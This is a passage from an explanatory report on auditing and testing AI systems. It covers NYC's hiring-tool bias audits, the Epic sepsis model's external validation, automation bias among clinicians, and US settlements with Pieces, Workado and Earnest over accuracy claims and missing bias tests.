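Gabani proposes a minimum checklist of five questions and applies it to the FAA Framework, a system of AI agents that investigates credit card fraud in about seven steps per case:

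| Question | What the FAA evaluation reported |
|---|---|
| How fast must the system answer, and how many cases reach the model? | No speed |
| What does each decision cost? | Tokens used, but no cost in money |
| What does the model's output trigger? | No explicit threshold |
| Does the evidence support the stated reasons? | Relevance and logical consistency, over 500 investigations |
| What happens when someone attacks the system? | No test |

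The FAA Framework is one of the best-documented systems in the review, but its evaluation properly addresses only one of the five questions. Gabani would classify a system without most of this evidence as a prototype.

None of the checklist's five questions covers the miss rate on live cases, so the bank could answer them all and still not know how many breaches its judge model misses. Gabani says the list is a minimum, and that organisations should separately report the effect on reviewers, including their accuracy, workload and whether they rely on the model too much. Only three of the 18 fraud sources contain any evidence from reviewers or users. Gabani's search also found no study of how appeals against such decisions turn out, and only one fraud paper that dealt directly with fraud changing over time.

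### New York's hiring audits

New York City went further than the EU by making independent audits compulsory. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an outside auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

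The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90. US regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The New York law requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

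For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates as a job seeker would, in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The search was not perfect, since emails to the employers turned up two more audits, but few employers had published anything that an ordinary applicant could find.

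The other 95% may not have broken the law. Many may not use such a tool, and others can decide that theirs does not count. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same software and both give its score a weight of 40%. If one gives the remaining 60% to the interview, the law does not apply. If the other divides it equally among three criteria, the law does apply, but nobody outside the company can see these weights.

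The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. When they asked employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue them. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The auditors also said that, in their experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Selective publication is a likely explanation, though the interviews do not show how common it is.

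### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. That result is closer to nine in 386 (2.3%) than it looks, because a single low ratio is enough for an audit to count towards the 53%. If each ratio has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, an audit that reports 25 independent ratios has a 44% chance of including at least one. A company that compares its own audit with either figure should first check what the researchers counted.

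A bigger problem is missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and had to leave them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are missing from the figures and all of them belonged to one group, that group's true selection rate would be somewhere in this range:

selected / (applied + x) to (selected + x) / (applied + x)

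Suppose another 300 applicants in the example above did not state their sex. If all 300 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 450 / 1,300, or 35%, and their impact ratio would be 0.69. If the tool had advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.15, but the audit would report 0.90 in both cases.

On this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. The true figure is unknown, and an auditor who says such a tool has "passed" is claiming too much.

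About 16% of the reports used invented data, which the city allows when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. About half of any group will then score above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. This is worse than the bank developer's 40 invented conversations, because the judge model was at least run on those.

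Audits that use real data can also mislead. For tools that score candidates, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half of all applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and men score a fifth of a standard deviation higher on average. About 540 men and 460 women score above the median, so the audit would report a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 100, about 60 will be men and 40 women, a ratio of 0.67.

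The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer may publish an audit whose data covers few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found audits from different employers with many identical results, and usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit.

Better auditors could have prevented some of these failures, but others are part of the law or the city's rules:

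| Failure | Where it lies |
|---|---|
| Employers decide whether their tool is covered | Law and rules |
| Nothing on age, disability or pregnancy | Law |
| No central register of audits, so new ones can overwrite old ones | Law and rules |
| Comparison at the median instead of the employer's own cut-off | Rules |
| Pooled data hides an employer's own results | Rules |
| Randomly generated scores | Audits |
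| Ratios above 1, which the official definition rules out, in 54% of audits | Audits |
| No date of first use, which employers must disclose, in 86% of audits | Publication |

Missing data belongs partly in both groups. An auditor can't stop applicants from declining to state their race, but can refuse to draw a confident conclusion when most of them decline.

The meaning of independence was also vague. In the interviews, some auditors said they also advised clients on how to improve their results, while others thought an auditor should never give advice. Some early audits came from another department of the employer, which described itself as independent. The law imposes no duties on vendors, and auditors also struggled to get data from them.

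### The city's own reviews

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and identified one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real and included the one the department identified, the department missed 16 of them, or 94%.

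The Comptroller tested this check much as an auditor tests a control, by repeating it on the same items. The result is strong evidence that the department's reviews were poor. It is not evidence about employers that should have published an audit but did not, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published one. DLA Piper adds that the department had its own workbook for such investigations and access to the city's technology office, but used neither for these reviews.

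The department relied mainly on complaints to find other violations. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because most of the test calls never reached it and its reviewers missed most of the potential problems in the material they examined.

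The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Citing limited resources, it declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which does many of these bias audits, so their firm stands to gain from stricter enforcement. Their account matches DLA Piper's on the main findings.

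The department has since received more money and staff under a new commissioner, and a division for research and data analysis. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools and customer-service chatbots before the department asks about them. More enforcement would deal with bad audits and missing notices, but would do much less about the median comparison or the definition of a covered tool, which the city would have to rewrite.

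### How audit firms check their own tools

Financial auditors now use AI, for instance to pick out unusual entries among millions of transactions. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), asked the six largest firms how they make sure such tools work. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) covers all the firms' automated tools, most of which do not use AI.

All six firms tested tools before allowing audit teams to use them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. Afterwards, the firms counted how many teams used the more popular tools, mainly to manage software licences, but none formally measured whether the tools made audits better or worse. A firm could therefore use a tool on hundreds of audits without knowing what share of suspicious entries it missed.

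Most firms retested a tool only when it changed, and generally relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice that a change called for a retest. This is unreliable for software that a vendor can update without notice. Two firms asked the person responsible to confirm every year whether anything significant had changed. One required a retest at least every three years, which would catch a missed change, though possibly very late.

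The FRC also found that only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in their approval forms. Some tools were in use before the approval process existed and had never gone through it. Some forms did not make clear whether a team had to complete them for a tool it had built for a single audit.

This evidence is mostly about design. The FRC read the firms' policies, held meetings and looked at a small sample of tools, but did not measure any tool's error rate. The evidence is also getting old. The firms answered in 2024, when they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids and were still planning how to adapt their approval processes to AI. They may well have adapted them since.

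A firm could measure how often a tool misses errors by running it on past audits in which staff later found an error in the accounts, and counting how often it flags the entries responsible. The sample would not be random, because it would exclude errors nobody has found, but the result would be far more informative than the number of teams with a licence.

### A sepsis model at one hospital

Hospitals have produced some of the clearest evidence that a supplier's test results may not hold elsewhere. Early treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of patient-record software, sold hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis.

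In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. With an alert whenever the score reached 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
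| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Of the 843 patients it correctly identified, 183 had not already received prompt antibiotics, so its practical benefit was even smaller.

A common measure of such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63. Hospitals define and record sepsis differently, so these results could both be right, but a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected a much better model than it got.

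Measured accuracy also depends on when the predictions are made. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues again studied the Epic model at Michigan. Its AUC was about 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to 0.5 when they counted only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. The bank's check could score misleadingly well for a similar reason if its test conversations included customers' later complaints, which the judge model would not have when ruling on a live conversation.

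These results come from a single hospital, and the 2021 Epic model is now out of date. But only some American hospitals were testing their predictive models locally by 2023, when a national survey asked about them. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, by Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, analysed replies from 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used such models. Of those, 61% had tested accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals were therefore using predictive models without having tested their accuracy locally.

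The survey has a much broader sample than the Michigan studies but far less depth. A hospital that compared only ten predictions with its records could truthfully report testing for accuracy. The figures also do not show how many models failed.

### People as a check on AI

Many organisations respond to doubts about an AI system by having a person review its output. Human review is also a check whose miss rate can be measured, and the results are not encouraging.

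In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast X-rays. The radiologists saw what they believed was an AI system's rating of each image, and the researchers had made some of the ratings wrong on purpose:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
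| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right. But a reviewer is there to catch the AI's errors, and even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. The study used only 50 images, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers, so the exact rates could differ in a clinic. Still, the fall in accuracy is much too large to dismiss for those reasons.

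Showing the reviewer the AI's reasons may not help much. In another 2023 experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own and about 62% of the time when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When they also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, they were right about 64% of the time, and chance could easily explain that small improvement. Some of the images highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians.

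The bank's reviewers are most likely to err by dismissing a real breach among the many false alarms. In the earlier example, the judge model catches 450 of the month's 500 breaches. If reviewers wrongly clear a fifth of those, the control as a whole catches 360. Its sensitivity is then 72% instead of 90%, and testing the judge model alone would not reveal the drop.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability than to have a human in the loop. Their concern is reasonable, because a reviewer who approves nearly everything can make a weak system look well supervised. But an accountable manager still needs to see the reviewers' error rate, just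 as they would need to see a judge model's.

The bank can measure that rate by planting known breaches among the flagged conversations, much as airports test their screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. If the bank planted 20 breaches a month and reviewers confirmed all 60 in a quarter, it could be fairly confident that they wrongly clear fewer than 5% of breaches like these. The planted cases must look like real ones, or reviewers will soon learn to recognise them. The bank must also leave them out of its breach counts.

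## Legal cases about claimed accuracy and missing tests

A company that exaggerates its test results or never runs the tests may have to answer to an enforcement agency as well as an auditor. In 2024 and 2025, US authorities settled with a hospital supplier over its published error rate, with a software seller over an accuracy claim, and with a lender that had allegedly not tested its models for bias. All three cases relied on general consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive practices, which was not written for AI. State attorneys general still police AI mainly through such older laws, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

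### Texas and Pieces Technologies

Pieces, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' condition and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that a model makes up. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General's Office announced a settlement over this and similar claims. The office had concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals, at least four of which were using the software in Texas.

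By the 3/n rule, supporting such a claim requires checking about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and finding no severe hallucinations. If reviewers find one, the required sample rises to about 474,000. If a physician needs five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, checking 300,000 takes 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Pieces had enough summaries for such a sample because it had announced a total of more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the advertised limit held, at most about 54 of those would contain a severe hallucination.

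When Pieces Technologies reached one million summaries, it claimed a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. About 3,000 summaries without a severe hallucination would be enough to support that claim. Outsiders cannot tell whether the software later became a hundred times better or the company changed how it measured the rate.

A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company selects summaries at random, a second AI model flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews the flagged ones. This saves the physicians a lot of time, but it misses any severe hallucination the second model doesn't flag. If that model catches 60% of them, Pieces needs 500,000 clean summaries instead of 300,000. It also needs evidence that the model catches 60%. At the advertised limit, a random 300,000 summaries would contain only about three severe hallucinations, too few to measure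 that rate, so the company would have to plant errors and count how many the model flags.

The rate also depends on what counts as severe. If 1% of summaries contain a hallucination, the claim is true only if fewer than one in a thousand of those is severe. A stricter reviewer who classed one in a hundred as severe would get ten times the advertised rate. Pieces created the severity scale itself. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports that the company pointed out that the industry had no common scale.

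Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its figure and paid no penalty. The agreement requires it to disclose how it defines and calculates any such metrics it advertises, and to tell customers about any known harmful uses of its products. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask to end it after one. Pieces complained that the attorney general's press release went further than the agreement, which did not mention the safety of its products.

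The arithmetic makes the advertised rate hard to believe without a very large test, though it does not prove the rate was false. Neither Healthcare Dive nor Legal Newsline reports how many summaries the company sampled, and Texas did not publish a corrected rate. The disclosure requirement is a sensible remedy because a hospital that knows the definition and the sample size can do the calculation itself.

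### The FTC and Workado

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company advertised 98% accuracy, and sometimes 98.3%, for text from ChatGPT, Claude and other models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, alleged in its *Complaint* that Workado lacked adequate evidence for these claims.

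Workado had neither built nor tested the model behind its tool. Two students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online for anyone to use free. They trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. The company said it had trained the tool on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

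The students' page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, gives the detector's results on research summaries, and the FTC quotes their results on other text:

| | Research summaries | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% at best |
| AI-written text detected | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| Human text wrongly flagged | About 3% | About 4% |

The last row is a calculation that assumes half of each test set was AI-written and both non-academic figures come from the same test.

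The students used 3,000 research summaries, enough to measure accuracy to within about half a percentage point. Workado's figure was close to their result, but the test used the wrong kind of text. The company needed a few hundred pieces of marketing copy, some from each AI model it named in its advertisements, rather than more research summaries.

In its press release, the FTC also misstated the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content. It gave 53%, which is only the share of AI-written text the tool detected. The difference matters to a student accused of cheating, who needs to know how often the tool flags human writing. If the 4% in the table is right, the tool rarely does, and it is much more informative than a coin toss, which would flag half of all human writing. The mistake does not weaken the case against the advertisement, because even an accuracy of 74.5% is far below the advertised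 98%.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 settled the matter. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order imposes no fine. The company may keep selling its detector, but it must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well the detector works. It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement.

The order also lists the test records that Workado must keep if it makes such claims. They include:

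- the test protocol, any changes to it, and the reasons for the methods and metrics
- the test data, with their sources and the share of each class
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the data suit the expected uses
- the statistical analysis, including preliminary results such as tables of right and wrong verdicts.

The company must also keep evidence that contradicts its claims. These requirements bind only Workado, but they would make a good checklist for the hypothetical bank. Its developer would have struggled to explain why 40 invented conversations suited the expected use.

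Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing. It declined, saying the order already required sufficient evidence. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the proposed order would have required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order refers to a provision on public statements but does not contain one. The FTC can therefore inspect the evidence behind any new claim, but customers may never see it.

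### Massachusetts and Earnest

Earnest, a student loan company, used models to help decide who got a loan and at what interest rate. It had made no particular claim about accuracy. In the *Assurance of Discontinuance* that settled the case in July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged, among other things, that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. A rule has a disparate impact if it disadvantages one group even though it does not mention the group and nobody intended the harm.

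Until September 2017, one model scored applicants partly on their college's "cohort default rate", the average rate at which borrowers from that college failed to repay their loans. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, but it did not publish the approval rates. A test could have compared approvals with and without the variable. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

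| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the cohort default rate | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Without it | 59% | 52% | 0.88 |

The lender would then check how well each version predicts defaults. If removing the variable makes little difference, the lender will find it hard to justify keeping it.

Such tests are difficult in practice, partly because US law generally stops lenders from asking student loan applicants about their race. Testers often estimate it from names and addresses instead. Results for small groups are also imprecise. With only 100 Black applicants, the true value of the 0.75 in the table could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9, even if the lender knew everyone's race.

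The state also alleged that Earnest had designed a later model at least partly to replicate its earlier lending decisions, in which underwriters had wide discretion. If a lender uses past decisions as reference labels, a model that copies the biases in those decisions will score well. Later repayment is a better reference, although nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

Under Earnest's policy, the compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the fair lending rules. According to the state, the officer never received one. An auditor who read only the policy might have approved the control's design and missed its failure in operation, which a request for a single certificate would have exposed.

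Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law. It agreed to pay $2.5 million, to stop using the cohort default rate and school rank, and to set up a system of tests and records:

| Subject | What Earnest agreed to |
|---|---|
| Testing | Fair lending tests every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee |
| Responsibility | An oversight team whose chairperson answers for the tests |
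| Inventory | Each model's data, parameters, dates of use and test results |
| Human decisions | A yearly review of underwriters' decisions, and controls on overrides |
| Records | Documentation of every decision for four years |
| Reporting | A first report after an internal review, then annual reports for three years |

This is close to the auditable control that the bank built for its advice rule, but it has no acceptance criterion. The agreement sets no maximum disparity or minimum number of applicants for a test. Earnest may hire outsiders for its first review but does not have to. The attorney general can ask for the raw data, which is probably a better safeguard than the lender's report on itself.

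The federal government, by contrast, has stopped using disparate impact analysis in fair lending cases, according to the National Law Review. On 1 December 2026, ABA Banking Journal reported that the American Bankers Association had filed a brief supporting the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule on the subject. Massachusetts based its allegation about the default rate partly on federal lending law, so a similar claim could become harder to bring. The state presented the missing tests as an unfair or deceptive practice under its own law, a claim that may hold up better.

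### How much the settlements prove

No court decided whether Texas, the FTC or Massachusetts was right. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so a settlement is weak evidence that every allegation was true. The Workado case is the most convincing because the students had published their test results and anyone could compare them with the advertisement. Pieces says it gave Texas extensive documentation of its metrics and calculations, but the public has not seen that documentation.

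Authorities also choose their cases, and a company that advertises 98% accuracy is an easier target than one that publishes nothing. These settlements are therefore weak evidence of how common bad testing is. They could also encourage companies to keep their test results private, as some New York employers did with their bias audits. But the Earnest case shows that a company can face legal action for having no test results.

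More recent federal actions have concerned other questions. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over an "active listening" marketing service. The firms had allegedly deceived customers by claiming to offer the service, so the dispute was not about how well it had been tested. In July, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the agency proposed a policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with state AI laws. A lender that retrains a model after a failed bias test may be unsure whether the warning applies, but it should at least record why it made the change and how the change affected accuracy.

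### Proposed Rule 707

If such a dispute reaches a federal court, the judge may have to decide whether an AI system's output can serve as evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side that calls an expert witness must show that four things are more likely than not: the testimony will help the court, it rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. A party that submits the output without calling an expert might avoid these requirements.

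Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary's rules committee published for comment in August 2025, would close this gap. Machine-generated evidence presented without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if that rule would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. In its draft note, the committee suggests asking whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances.

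If a university used the output of Workado's detector in court to show that a student's essay was AI-written, the 98.2% result would not help much, because it comes from research summaries. The university would need a test on student essays, including essays by second-language writers if the student was one.

Some critics consider the proposal unnecessary because judges can already apply Rule 702 or insist on an expert. The Justice Department's representative on the advisory committee voted against it. Others fear that it would encourage parties to do without experts, leaving nobody for the other side to cross-examine. The draft note states that this is not the aim, but a party may still try to do without an expert to save the fee. Critics also find the term "machine-generated" too broad and "simple scientific instruments" too vague.

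The objection about experts is the most serious, because a judge can hardly assess a test set without someone to explain it. A judge who takes the proposed rule seriously may require an expert anyway, which would be an acceptable result.

The proposed rule was published in August 2025, and its comment period closed on 16 February 2026. It is not yet in force. The Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court would have to approve it, and Congress would then have a period in which to block it, so it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. It would bind only federal courts.

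### What an auditor accepts and what a court admits

An auditor asks whether a control worked for the whole population throughout a period. A judge deciding admissibility asks whether one piece of evidence is reliable enough to consider in one dispute, and the other side can still challenge that evidence after the judge admits it. A court could therefore accept evidence from the bank's judge model even if the model's miss rate exceeded the bank's own 5% limit. A court could also reject evidence from a model that had satisfied an auditor, for example if the bank had never tested the model on conversations like the disputed one.

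A judge model's decision to pass a conversation can be strong evidence in an audit but weak evidence in a lawsuit, because disputed conversations are more likely to contain breaches. Suppose the model misses 10% of breaches and wrongly flags 2% of compliant conversations, and one in 200 conversations contains a breach. A randomly chosen conversation that the model passed then has about a 0.05% chance of containing a breach. Now suppose a customer sues over a conversation, and half of such complaints are justified. If the model passed that conversation, the chance of a breach is about 9%. The chance rises to 37% if the advice built up over ten turns and the model misses 58% of such cases, as the BlackRock team found.

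The unlogged conversations on the messaging app are a serious problem for an auditor, but they may not matter to a court if the disputed conversation took place on the website and the bank kept a copy of it.

If a copy of the conversation exists, the court can read what the assistant wrote and has little need for the model's assessment of it. US courts already have procedures for certifying electronic records, including copies that a hash shows to be identical to the original. If the bank deleted the conversation under its retention policy before the customer complained, the model's assessment may be most of the bank's remaining evidence, and the court will probably want to know how the bank tested the model.
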